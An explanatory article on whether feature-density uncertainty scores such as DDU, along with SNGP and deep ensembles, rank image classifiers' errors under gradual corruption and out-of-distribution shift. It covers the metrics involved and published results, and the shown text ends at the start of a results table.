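# Independent tests of feature-density uncertainty under dataset shift

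## What does it mean for an uncertainty score to hold up under dataset shift?

An image classifier sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, such as cat, truck and aeroplane. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which assign a class to every picture, including pictures that show nothing on the list. Researchers therefore attach an uncertainty score to each prediction, a number that is higher when the prediction deserves less trust.

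Feature-density methods compute an uncertainty score from a single trained network. They fit Gaussian distributions to the network's internal representations of its training images, then score a new image as unfamiliar if its representation falls where the fitted density is low. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU) is the main example. It is attractive because it needs only one network, while a deep ensemble, the usual standard of comparison, trains and runs several networks separately and averages their predictions.

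Dataset shift is any difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. Developers usually test an image classifier on images from the same source as its training images. In use, it also receives images taken in fog, through low-quality lenses or in unfamiliar towns, and images of animals outside its list of classes. A system that abstains or asks a person for help when it is uncertain needs its uncertainty score to be high on the inputs it gets wrong. Whether a feature-density score meets that need depends on the kind of shift, and test results also depend on what the test measures.

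### From image to score

A stack of layers turns the image into a vector of numbers, its features. An output layer turns the features into one number per class, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The network predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence. A common uncertainty score is the softmax entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, where $p_k$ is the probability the network assigns to class $k$. It is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally probable. Computing it requires no extra training and almost no extra computation.

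Softmax probabilities can be badly misleading when read as confidence. Softmax exponentiates the logits, which turns a modest gap between them into a large gap between probabilities. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%.

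A softmax can go wrong like this partly because uncertainty has two sources. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity or noise in the data. A scrawled digit may be halfway between a 1 and a 7, for example, and more training data would not settle which it is. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of training data, so more data would reduce it. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) explains that a single set of predicted probabilities captures aleatoric uncertainty but treats the probabilities themselves as certain. The network that gave the noise image 91% had not been trained on anything like it, and nothing in the output reflected that. DDU uses low feature density as a sign of this missing epistemic uncertainty.

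An image has no known correct value for epistemic uncertainty, so researchers judge an uncertainty score by how well it works in a task. *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) names two common tasks. In selective prediction, the model makes no prediction on the inputs with the highest uncertainty, and researchers measure its performance on the rest. In out-of-distribution detection, researchers test how well the score identifies inputs from a source that the training data did not cover.

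### What can change about the images

In gradual covariate shift, the inputs change by increasing amounts while the correct labels stay the same. For example, a photograph of a frog keeps the label "frog" as it becomes more blurred, until nobody could tell what it shows. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that uncertainty should ideally rise as the shift grows and accuracy falls.

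Much of the evidence on gradual shift comes from two sets of corrupted photographs, CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C. The originals, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, are collections of small colour images in 10 and 100 classes, each with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. The corruptions come from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, who wrote programs for 15 of them in four categories:

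- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each of the 15 corruptions has five severities, so every test image has 75 corrupted versions. Hendrycks and Dietterich built the benchmark for ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, and released a CIFAR-10 version alongside it. CIFAR-100-C applies the same corruptions and severities to the CIFAR-100 test images. The networks are not supposed to be trained on these corruptions.

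Different corruptions at the same severity level do not all do the same harm. At severity 3, for example, fog often hides the object more than a change of brightness does. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide each network's error on a corruption by the error of an older reference network. They also supplied a spare corruption for each category, and some researchers include these. Ovadia and colleagues, for instance, used 16 types instead of 15, so figures from different papers do not always cover the same images.

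Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs here are usually images of a class that was absent from training, so the network has no correct answer to give. Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the training classes, and far-OOD inputs do not. For a CIFAR-10 network, photographs of other objects and animals from CIFAR-100 are a common near-OOD test, and pictures of house numbers are a common far-OOD test. Which datasets count as near or far is a matter of convention. For ImageNet networks, *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026), a software package and benchmark for uncertainty methods, follows current practice in treating the image sets SSB-hard and NINCO as near, and wildlife photographs (iNaturalist) and surface textures as far.

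New classes are hard for any score that depends on a classifier's own features. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a network that has learned only to tell cars from trucks. If a picture of a dog shares the features that separate trucks from cars, the network may call it a truck with high confidence. They object that neither feature-based nor uncertainty-based scores measure whether an image comes from a different source or is misclassified. A feature-based score measures whether the image's features lie far from those of the training images, and an uncertainty-based score measures whether the network is uncertain which of its existing classes to choose.

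When an out-of-distribution (OOD) image belongs to a new class, every prediction the network can make is wrong, so detecting the image also detects an error. But the network may still classify a corrupted image of a known class correctly. If it classifies most mildly blurred frogs correctly, for example, a score that flags all of them flags mostly correct predictions.

### Three demands on a score

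When a paper reports good uncertainty under shift, it may mean that shifted inputs get higher scores than ordinary ones (shift detection), that wrong predictions get higher scores than right ones (error ranking), or that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies (calibration). *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard example of calibration: out of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right.

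In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel treated error prediction and out-of-distribution detection as separate problems and tested the same softmax score on both. Research on detecting classifier failures then split into separate fields, each with its own metrics and baselines. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) counted four. The paper also criticizes tests in which all the failures come from shifts that change the label. It argues that in most applications, some failures will come from familiar classes that only look different.

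Safety engineers add a monitor to a network to discard bad predictions, so *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that researchers should judge monitors by how well they do that, rather than by how well they detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. In its experiments, comparing monitors by OOD detection did not identify the one that was best at catching errors. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) takes up the argument that OOD detection is at best a rough proxy for errors, because a model can succeed on some inputs from outside its training distribution and fail on some from inside it.

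Two networks can rank differently depending on whether their uncertainty is tested on detecting unfamiliar kinds of images or on giving low confidence to mistakes. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) compares two copies of a small network trained on CIFAR-100, one in the ordinary way and one with CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another. The CutMix network was better at telling CIFAR-100 images from handwritten digits, but worse at giving low confidence to its own mistakes on CIFAR-100.

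### How researchers measure each demand

The usual measure for both detection and ranking is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It compares a group P, whose members should score high, with a group N, whose members should score low. The AUROC is the share of all possible pairs, one member from each group, in which the member of P scores higher, with ties counting half. A random score gets 0.5, a perfect score gets 1.0, and a score that tends to rank members of N above members of P gets less than 0.5.

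The meaning of an AUROC depends on how the two groups, P and N, are defined. For shift-detection AUROC, P contains the shifted or OOD inputs and N the ordinary ones, regardless of whether the network classified them correctly. Error-ranking AUROC instead puts wrong predictions in P and right ones in N, wherever the images came from. Papers often print plain "AUROC" for both.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. This suits a feature density, which has no natural scale, but it also means that AUROC cannot test calibration. If all of a network's confidences were rescaled to lie between 0.98 and 0.99 without changing their order, the AUROC would not change.

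Calibration needs a different measure, and the common choice is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the $n$ predictions into $M$ bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ of similar confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct predictions in it, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

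Guo and colleagues measure calibration error using bins of equal width. An error of zero is perfect, but Ovadia and colleagues point out that a model can achieve it by returning the overall class frequencies for every input, which gives the user no information about any particular one.

The accuracy-rejection curve comes closest to how a cautious system would work. Researchers remove a growing share of the most uncertain predictions and plot the accuracy on those that remain. The curve rises if the score is useful and stays flat if the score is random, because a random score removes right and wrong answers in proportion. The area under the curve summarizes this in one number, and Hofman, Damke and colleagues treat it as the standard protocol for selective prediction.

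That area depends on both the quality of the score and the accuracy of the network. A random score on a network that is right 90% of the time gets an area of 0.90, almost as large as the 0.91 or so that a perfect score gets on a network that is right 60% of the time. This complicates any comparison with ensembles, because an ensemble that classifies more images correctly gets a larger area even if its score is no better at separating errors from correct predictions.

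Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, introduced a measure meant to reduce this bias, the relative area under the lift curve (rAULC). Order the predictions from least to most uncertain. Let $F(q)$ be the accuracy among the least uncertain fraction $q$ of them, and let $F_R(q)$ be the same quantity for a random ordering, which on average is just the network's overall accuracy. With $S$ steps of width $s$,

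$$\text{AULC} = -1 + \sum_{i=1}^{S} s\,\frac{F(q_i)}{F_R(q_i)}, \qquad \text{rAULC} = \frac{\text{AULC}}{\text{AULC}_{\text{optimal}}}$$

where $\text{AULC}_{\text{optimal}}$ belongs to a hypothetical score that places every right prediction before every wrong one. Postels and colleagues use one step per prediction, $s = 1/N$. A random ordering gets 0, a perfect one gets 1, and a score that is lower for wrong predictions than for right ones comes out negative.

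Two terms are easy to misread. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier use AULC for the area under a loss-rejection curve, where lower is better. Postels and colleagues use "calibration" to mean error ranking, the ability to sort right predictions from wrong ones. Most of the single-network methods they tested do not output probabilities, so ECE does not apply to them, and error ranking was the part of calibration that they could still check.

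### Two scores on 200 images

Suppose a network correctly classifies 90 of 100 clean images and 60 of 100 corrupted images. Across both sets, it gets 150 right and 50 wrong.

Score A measures only corruption, so it ranks every corrupted image above every clean one, with the images within each group in random order. Score B measures only error, so it ranks every wrong prediction above every right one, again with random order within each group.

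To test shift detection, each of 100 corrupted images is paired with each of 100 clean images, giving 10,000 pairs. A random score assigns the corrupted image higher uncertainty in half of the pairs on average.

| Corrupted image | Clean image | Pairs | Won by A | Won by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | 40 × 90 = 3,600 | 3,600 | 3,600 |
| right | right | 60 × 90 = 5,400 | 5,400 | 2,700 |
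| wrong | wrong | 40 × 10 = 400 | 400 | 200 |
| right | wrong | 60 × 10 = 600 | 600 | 0 |
| Total | | 10,000 | 10,000 | 6,500 |

Score A has a shift-detection AUROC of 1.0, while score B has only 0.65. For error ranking, there are 50 × 150 = 7,500 pairs of one wrong and one right prediction.

| Wrong prediction | Right prediction | Pairs | Won by A | Won by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| corrupted | clean | 40 × 90 = 3,600 | 3,600 | 3,600 |
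| corrupted | corrupted | 40 × 60 = 2,400 | 1,200 | 2,400 |
| clean | clean | 10 × 90 = 900 | 450 | 900 |
| clean | corrupted | 10 × 60 = 600 | 0 | 600 |
| Total | | 7,500 | 5,250 | 7,500 |

At detecting errors, score B has a perfect 1.0 and score A gets 0.70. The demands therefore favor different scores, and anyone who wants to catch mistakes would choose the wrong one by relying on a benchmark for shift detection. Suppose the system is allowed to pass 50 of the 200 images to a person. With score B it passes on exactly the 50 errors, while with score A it passes on 50 corrupted images at random, about 30 of which it had classified correctly. Score A therefore raises accuracy only from 75% on all 200 images to 80% on the remaining 150.

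Score A's error-ranking AUROC is 0.70 when clean and corrupted images are pooled, but only 0.5, no better than chance, within each group. The whole gain comes from the 3,600 pairs that compare a corrupted error with a clean success. Pooling raises score A's AUROC because corrupted images are harder on average. This doesn't help on a foggy day, when every image is corrupted, and accuracy on the images the system keeps stays at about 60% however many it hands over. Score A's rAULC is likewise 0 within either group and about 0.48 when the groups are pooled.

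Pooling can also make a score look worse. Suppose a score ranked errors perfectly within each group but rated every corrupted image as more uncertain than every clean one. It would misorder the 600 pairs of a clean error and a corrupted success, so its pooled result would fall from 1.0 to 0.92. Pooling can also hide miscalibration from ECE. If the network stated a confidence of 0.75 for all 200 images, its pooled ECE would be zero, although it would be underconfident by 0.15 on the clean images and overconfident by 0.15 on the corrupted ones.

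Published results on gradual shift often pool images across severities. For their main comparison, Postels and colleagues combine the clean test images with all five severities of one corruption, compute AUROC and rAULC on the combined set, and average the results over corruptions. They also plot both measures for each severity separately. A score that responds only to how blurred an image is can benefit from pooling, but to do well within a single severity it has to separate wrong predictions from right ones.

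## How do feature densities, Gaussian-process layers and ensembles measure uncertainty?

DDU computes its uncertainty score from a network's features. SNGP, the Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Process, replaces the network's output layer with a Gaussian process. A deep ensemble compares the outputs of several networks. DDU and SNGP rely on unfamiliar images having features far from those of the training images, which ordinary training does not guarantee.

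### Feature collapse

A classifier is trained only to tell its classes apart, so it can discard whatever else an image contains. Postels and colleagues explain that it may then give images from outside the training data the same features as familiar ones, a problem called feature collapse. If two images have the same features, any density or distance computed from those features is also the same, and no later step can tell the images apart.

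Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) tested three networks for this problem in the preprint of *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, which introduced DDU. They trained each network on a mixture of clear and deliberately ambiguous handwritten digits, fitted one Gaussian per class to its features, and checked whether low density picked out pictures of clothing. The detection AUROC, in percent, was 71 for LeNet, a small early network, 89 for VGG-16, a deeper one, and 99.9 for a ResNet-18 with the two safeguards described below. Softmax entropy, the baseline that takes the least compute, scored 83 or 84 on all three networks, so it beat feature density on LeNet. The networks also differ in size and depth, so the safeguards may not explain the whole gap.

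### The two-sided Lipschitz condition

To prevent collapse, DDU and SNGP try to keep distances between features roughly in line with distances between images. If $f$ turns an image into features, $d_I$ is a distance between images and $d_F$ a distance between features, the condition is

$$K_L\, d_I(x_1,x_2) \;\le\; d_F\bigl(f(x_1),f(x_2)\bigr) \;\le\; K_U\, d_I(x_1,x_2)$$

for all pairs of images and some positive constants $K_L$ and $K_U$. The lower bound keeps different images from landing on the same features. The upper bound keeps a small change in the image from moving the features a long way. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in the published version of *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, call these two properties sensitivity and smoothness.

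Residual connections help with the lower bound. A residual block adds its input back to its output, $h(x) = x + g(x)$, so information in $x$ survives unless $g$ cancels it. Suppose $g$ never stretches a distance by more than a factor $\alpha$. Then the block can shrink the distance between two inputs to no less than $1-\alpha$ times its original size and stretch it to no more than $1+\alpha$ times. Over $L-1$ blocks the factors multiply:

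$$(1-\alpha)^{L-1}\,\lVert x-x'\rVert \;\le\; \lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert \;\le\; (1+\alpha)^{L-1}\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020), the original SNGP paper, builds on this result, but the result guarantees little in a deep network. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and ten blocks, the distance between two feature vectors could be anywhere from about 0.001 to 58 times the distance between the images.

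Both methods limit $\alpha$ with spectral normalization. The largest singular value of a weight matrix $W$ is the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector. At every training step, the software computes an estimate $\hat\lambda$ of this value and, if $\hat\lambda$ exceeds a chosen cap $c$, replaces $W$ with $cW/\hat\lambda$. This sets only an upper bound on stretching, so both methods also need residual connections.

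The lower bound is positive only if $\alpha$ is below 1, but researchers tune the cap $c$ and often set it above 1. Mukhoti and colleagues used a cap of 3 for their digit network. Liu and colleagues explain that other parts of a network, such as batch normalization, also rescale its layers, so the cap does not translate directly into $\alpha$. In *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), the extended account of SNGP, Liu, Padhy and colleagues call strict preservation of distances impossible in practice and probably undesirable. A network usually has fewer features than its input has pixel values, so it must lose information, and a very tight cap pushes each block towards copying its input.

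Spectral normalization works with ordinary straight-line (L2) distance, but Postels and colleagues note that a suitable distance is hard to choose for high-dimensional data such as images. Moving a photograph sideways by one pixel can change many pixel values without changing what it shows. They add that researchers do not fully understand how spectral normalization interacts with a network's architecture and training. An older single-network method, Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification (DUQ), penalizes the network's gradients instead and scores an image by its distance from the nearest learned class center. Mukhoti and colleagues prefer spectral normalization because it is faster and makes training more stable.

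### DDU: one Gaussian per class

DDU has three steps:

1. Train a residual network with spectral normalization as an ordinary softmax classifier.
2. Run the training images through the finished network once. For each class $c$, compute the mean $\mu_c$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_c$ of the features, and the share $\pi_c$ of training images in that class.
3. For a new image with features $z$, compute the density under all the Gaussians together.

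If class $c$ has $n_c$ of the $N$ training images, with features $z_i$, the calculations are

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i \in c} z_i, \qquad \Sigma_c = \frac{1}{n_c-1}\sum_{i \in c}(z_i-\mu_c)(z_i-\mu_c)^\top, \qquad \pi_c = \frac{n_c}{N}$$

$$q(z) = \sum_y q(z\mid y)\,q(y) = \sum_c \pi_c\,\mathcal{N}(z;\mu_c,\Sigma_c)$$

A low $q(z)$ means high epistemic uncertainty. Mukhoti and colleagues also make two small changes to the network in step 1 that preserve more of the input. Where a shortcut connection shrinks the image, they average neighboring values instead of reading one out of every four. They also let 1% of each negative activation through instead of setting it to zero, as the usual activation function does.

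The covariance matrices make the density depend on direction. If the features of frog images vary a lot in one direction and very little in another, a small departure in the second direction lowers the density more than an equal departure in the first. An earlier method used a single covariance matrix for all classes. Mukhoti and colleagues found that a separate matrix for each class worked better in every comparison except those with pictures of house numbers.

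Estimating a separate covariance matrix for each class takes a lot of data. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, while the main network in these experiments, a Wide-ResNet-28-10, has 640 features. A covariance matrix estimated from fewer images than features has no inverse, so software has to adjust it before computing a density, for instance by adding a small constant to its diagonal.

$q(z)$ sums over the classes, so it is high for an image close to any class, even the wrong one.

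Steps 2 and 3 don't change the network's predictions or its softmax probabilities, and developers can recalibrate those probabilities without affecting the density. Mukhoti and colleagues advise against using Bayes' rule to compute class probabilities from the Gaussians, because the Gaussians that best describe where features lie generally don't give the best class probabilities.

DDU therefore produces two scores, a density and a softmax entropy, and the density is meant to be checked first. If the density is low, the image is unfamiliar and the softmax should not be trusted. If it is high, the entropy shows whether the image is a clear example of one class (low entropy) or ambiguous between several (high entropy).

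Mukhoti and colleagues tested whether feature density tracks a lack of training data and softmax entropy does not, by training networks on 10%, 20% and 100% of CIFAR-10. As the training set grew, the average log density of the test images rose as expected, from −1,715 to −1,290 to −325. The average softmax entropy showed no trend, at 0.32, 0.23 and 0.27. These are averages over whole test sets, so they do not show whether the images with low density were the ones the network misclassified.

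A second test used active learning, in which a model repeatedly picks the images to be labeled next. The pool held 1,000 clear digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. A model that picked by density reached 70% accuracy on clear digits with 240 labels, while one that picked by softmax entropy never got past about 50%. Entropy is high for ambiguous digits, so the second model picked images that were of little use for training.

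DDU's rule uses two scores, but a test that ranks predictions from least to most uncertain needs one number per image, and testers usually choose the density. The authors acknowledge that clear and ambiguous digits have overlapping densities, so DDU relies on the softmax rather than the density to find mistakes on ambiguous images of known classes. The two-score rule also sorts images into groups but doesn't rank them all on one scale, so a person who wants to abstain on, say, the most uncertain 20% still has to decide how to combine the scores.

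### SNGP: an output layer that accounts for distance

In an ordinary network, the logit for class $k$ is the inner product of the features with a learned weight vector $\beta_k$. The network's confidence depends on how far the features are from the boundaries between classes. It can therefore assign high confidence to an image whose features are far from those of all the training data, as long as they are also far from these boundaries.

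A Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions, avoids this. Its kernel determines how closely a function's values at two points are related. SNGP uses the kernel $\exp(-\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2/2)$, where $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the features of two images. This kernel equals 1 when the features are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The variance of the process is low near the training data and rises to a fixed maximum far from it.

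An exact calculation would need to invert a matrix with a row and a column for every training image, 50,000 of each for CIFAR. SNGP approximates it in these steps:

1. Pass the features $h(x)$ through a fixed random layer, $\phi(x) = \sqrt{2/D}\,\cos(-W h(x) + b)$. The software draws $W$ and $b$ at random once and never trains them. The inner product of two such vectors, known as random Fourier features, approximates the kernel. Liu and colleagues used $D = 1{,}024$.
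2. Compute each logit as $\phi(x)^\top\beta_k$ and train the weights $\beta_k$ together with the rest of the network, with spectral normalization on the hidden layers.
3. In the last round of training, estimate how uncertain each $\beta_k$ still is. The Laplace approximation treats the weights as Gaussian around their trained values, with a covariance matrix $\hat\Sigma_k$ given by

$$\hat\Sigma_k^{-1} = I + \sum_i w_{ik}\,\phi(x_i)\,\phi(x_i)^\top, \qquad w_{ik} = p_{ik}\,(1-p_{ik})$$

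4. For a new image, compute the variance of each logit, $\mathrm{var}_k(x) = \phi(x)^\top\hat\Sigma_k\,\phi(x)$.
5. Use the variance to make the predicted probabilities more even.

In step 3, $p_{ik}$ is the probability that the trained network assigns to class $k$ for training image $x_i$. Each training image reduces the uncertainty in the direction of its own $\phi(x_i)$. Directions that no training image covers keep their initial uncertainty, and a new image $x$ whose $\phi(x)$ points in such a direction gets a high variance.

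For step 5, the original paper draws ten sets of logits from the Gaussian and averages the resulting softmax probabilities. The extended version uses a formula instead, which Liu and colleagues found to perform about as well:

$$p(y\mid x) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{logit}(x)}{\sqrt{1+\lambda\,\mathrm{var}(x)}}\right), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\pi}{8}$$

If two classes have logits 4 and 0, the network's confidence is 0.98 with no variance. A variance of 20 divides the logits by about 3 and lowers the confidence to 0.79. With the kernel above, the variance cannot go much above 1, which lowers the confidence only to 0.97. The extended version therefore includes a scale factor for the kernel, which developers fit on held-out familiar images. Far from the training data, the logits also shrink toward zero because the kernel between the new image and every training image approaches zero.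 All classes then have roughly equal probability.

Liu and colleagues derive this behavior from a worst-case argument. If nothing is known about the labels outside the training domain, a classifier minimizes its worst possible loss by using the model's predictions inside the domain and giving every class the same probability outside it. They note that this is conservative when an unfamiliar class is related to a known one. For example, if a classifier was trained on trucks but not pickup trucks, there is some reason for it to give "truck" a higher probability than other classes for a pickup.

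SNGP's class probabilities also reflect an image's distance from the training data, so an even split may mean that the image is far from that data or that it falls between two known classes. Mukhoti and colleagues consider this a disadvantage compared with DDU, which gives a separate score for each. SNGP has the advantage that researchers can test its probabilities for calibration, which they cannot do with a density.

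### Deep ensembles: disagreement between networks

The $M$ networks in a deep ensemble usually share one architecture and differ in their random starting points. Their averaged probabilities are $\bar p = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m$. Researchers use two uncertainty scores. Predictive entropy is the entropy of the average, $H[\bar p]$. Mutual information subtracts the average entropy of the individual networks:

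$$I = H[\bar p] - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H[p_m]$$

What remains measures how much the networks disagree. With two networks and two classes, for example:

| Network 1 | Network 2 | Average | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.99 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.06 | 0 |

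When both networks in an ensemble give the same two classes equal probability, the image is probably ambiguous. When each network is highly confident in a different one of those classes, the training data probably included too few similar images. Predictive entropy is the same in both cases, while mutual information is high only when the networks disagree. Both scores are low when the networks confidently predict the same class, even if that class is wrong.

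In the active-learning test with ambiguous digits, an ensemble that picked images by mutual information did well, while picking by predictive entropy did worse than picking by DDU's density. Few images are ambiguous in clean datasets such as CIFAR-10, so predictive entropy is usually a good guide to unfamiliarity as well.

The formula also leads to an argument against relying on one network's softmax. Suppose an ensemble has about the same predictive entropy on two images but disagrees much more about the first. The average entropy of its members must then be lower on the first image, so at least one member is more certain about that image than about the second. Mukhoti and colleagues conclude that nobody can know in advance whether a particular network's softmax entropy will rank two such images correctly. Their proof shows that some members rank them wrongly, but not how often this happens.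 In their experiments, softmax entropy was often a respectable detector.

Liu and colleagues argue that ensembles and distance-aware layers fix different problems. Averaging ordinary networks mainly adds uncertainty near the boundaries between classes and may leave confidence high far from the data. On a toy problem with two crescents of points, an ensemble was uncertain only along the boundary, while SNGP was uncertain wherever there was no training data. Mukhoti and colleagues got the same pattern with DDU, but they caution that ensembles are known to do badly on this problem because it is so simple that all the members generalize the same way. Liu and colleagues recommend combining the two approaches by using ensembles of SNGP networks when resources allow.

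### What DDU's authors reported

The main evidence for DDU is a set of out-of-distribution detection tests with the Wide-ResNet-28-10, averaged over 25 runs. The unfamiliar images came from SVHN (photographs of house numbers), from Tiny-ImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes) and, for networks trained on CIFAR-10, from CIFAR-100. Mukhoti and colleagues published these detection AUROCs, in percent, in 2023:

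| Score | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 vs Tiny-ImageNet | CIFAR-100 vs SVHN | CIFAR-100 vs Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 94.44 | 89.39 | 88.42 | 77.42 | 81.53 |
| SNGP | 94.0 | 91.13 | 89.97 | 85.71 | 78.85 |
| DDU density | 97.86 | 91.34 | 91.07 | 87.53 | 83.13 |
| Five networks, predictive entropy | 97.73 | 92.13 | 90.06 | 79.54 | 82.95 |
| Five networks, mutual information | 97.18 | 91.33 | 90.90 | 77.00 | 82.82 |

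When trained on CIFAR-10, DDU, which uses one network with Gaussians, does about as well as an ensemble of five networks. DDU and the ensemble's predictive entropy are too close to separate on SVHN, the ensemble leads by 0.8 points on CIFAR-100, and DDU leads by 1.0 on Tiny-ImageNet. When trained on CIFAR-100, DDU leads the ensemble by 8 points on SVHN and is about level with it on Tiny-ImageNet. The ensemble classified more images correctly with both training sets, 96.6% against 96.0% on CIFAR-10 and 82.8% against 81.0% on CIFAR-100.

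SNGP's place in the ranking depends on who ran the test and how. In the original SNGP paper, SNGP beat an ensemble of ten networks at detecting SVHN from CIFAR-10, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.990 to the ensemble's 0.964. In the DDU table, the ensemble is well ahead of SNGP on the same pair of datasets. The two papers used different measures and different uncertainty scores, so their numbers can't be compared directly. Liu and colleagues scored unfamiliar images with the Dempster-Shafer metric, which depends on the overall size of the logits, and reported that it works better than alternatives for distance-aware models. Mukhoti and colleagues used the entropy of SNGP's averaged probabilities.

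An experiment in the preprint separates the effect of the density from that of spectral normalization (SN), by computing both scores on a single Wide-ResNet-28-10 with and without it:

| Score | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 vs Tiny-ImageNet | CIFAR-100 vs SVHN | CIFAR-100 vs Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy, no SN | 94.44 | 89.39 | 88.42 | 77.42 | 81.53 |
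| Softmax entropy, with SN | 94.05 | 90.02 | 89.07 | 85.37 | 82.57 |
| Density, no SN | 96.08 | 90.94 | 90.62 | 87.54 | 78.13 |
| Density, with SN | 97.86 | 91.34 | 91.07 | 87.53 | 83.13 |

For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the density helped in every comparison, and spectral normalization added less than two points to its score. Mukhoti and colleagues infer that residual connections matter more than spectral normalization. The CIFAR-100 results were less consistent. Without spectral normalization, the density was worse than softmax entropy at detecting Tiny-ImageNet, and adding it raised the density's score by 5 points. On SVHN, spectral normalization made no difference to the density's score but raised that of softmax entropy by 8 points, so the single network's softmax entropy beat the five-network ensemble by nearly 6 points.

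DDU's largest win is its 8-point lead over the ensemble on CIFAR-100 against SVHN. The ensemble's members were trained without spectral normalization, so the lead may come partly from the difference in training rather than from the uncertainty score alone. An ensemble of spectrally normalized networks would be a fairer comparison, but the table does not include one.

DDU's density nearly matched ensembles on three other networks trained on CIFAR-10 (ResNet-50, ResNet-110 and DenseNet-121), but not on VGG-16, which has no residual connections. On VGG-16, it scored 86.4 against CIFAR-100 images, compared with 89.0 for an ensemble, and spectral normalization did not help.

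The CIFAR figures are the same in the 2021 preprint and the 2023 publication, but the ImageNet figures differ. In the preprint, DDU with a ResNet-50 detects ImageNet-O, a set of difficult photographs from outside the ImageNet classes, with an AUROC of 59.4. A three-network ensemble scores 51.2 using predictive entropy and 55.5 using mutual information. The published figures are 71.3, 60.3 and 62.4, respectively. DDU leads in both versions, but anyone quoting its ImageNet result should say which version it comes from.

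All of these results concern shift detection, as does Mukhoti and colleagues' plot for corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Their published paper also includes one test involving prediction errors. On Pascal VOC, a collection of photographs in which a network must label every pixel, they measured how often confident predictions were right and how often wrong predictions were uncertain. DDU's density did better on both measures than a three-network ensemble. The test images came from the collection's own validation set, so the comparison involved no deliberate dataset shift.

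## Do density scores predict errors as images are gradually corrupted?

In 2022, Postels and colleagues tested whether DDU, SNGP and four related single-network methods give higher uncertainty to their wrong predictions as images become more corrupted. DDU's density came last on both CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, behind even the softmax entropy of an ordinary network. The papers that introduced these methods had mostly reported out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. A score can do well at OOD detection without depending on the classifier, but to rank errors it has to reflect which predictions that classifier gets wrong.

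### Nine methods on corrupted CIFAR images

All nine methods used the same type of network, a ResNet-50 according to the main text, and each result is an average over five training runs. The AUROC and rAULC figures are the pooled ones described earlier. Postels and colleagues calculated them for each of the 15 corruptions from 60,000 predictions, on the clean test images and all five severities, and then averaged over the corruptions. Both measure how well uncertainty scores rank wrong predictions above correct ones, although the paper calls them measures of "calibration".

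The three baselines are softmax entropy, a deep ensemble, and Monte Carlo (MC) dropout. MC dropout uses a single network that randomly switches off some of its units, both during training and when making predictions. Its predictions for the same image therefore differ slightly between runs, and their disagreement is the uncertainty score.

Three of the other single-network methods also score an image by the density of its features, but they prevent feature collapse differently from DDU. MIR trains the network to keep enough information in its features to reconstruct the image. DCU first trains the network to tell individual images apart. PostNet learns the densities together with the classifier instead of fitting them afterwards. DUQ, the older method that measures the distance to the nearest class center, did not converge on CIFAR-100.

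| Method | Uncertainty score | CIFAR-10-C AUROC | CIFAR-10-C rAULC | CIFAR-100-C AUROC | CIFAR-100-C rAULC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
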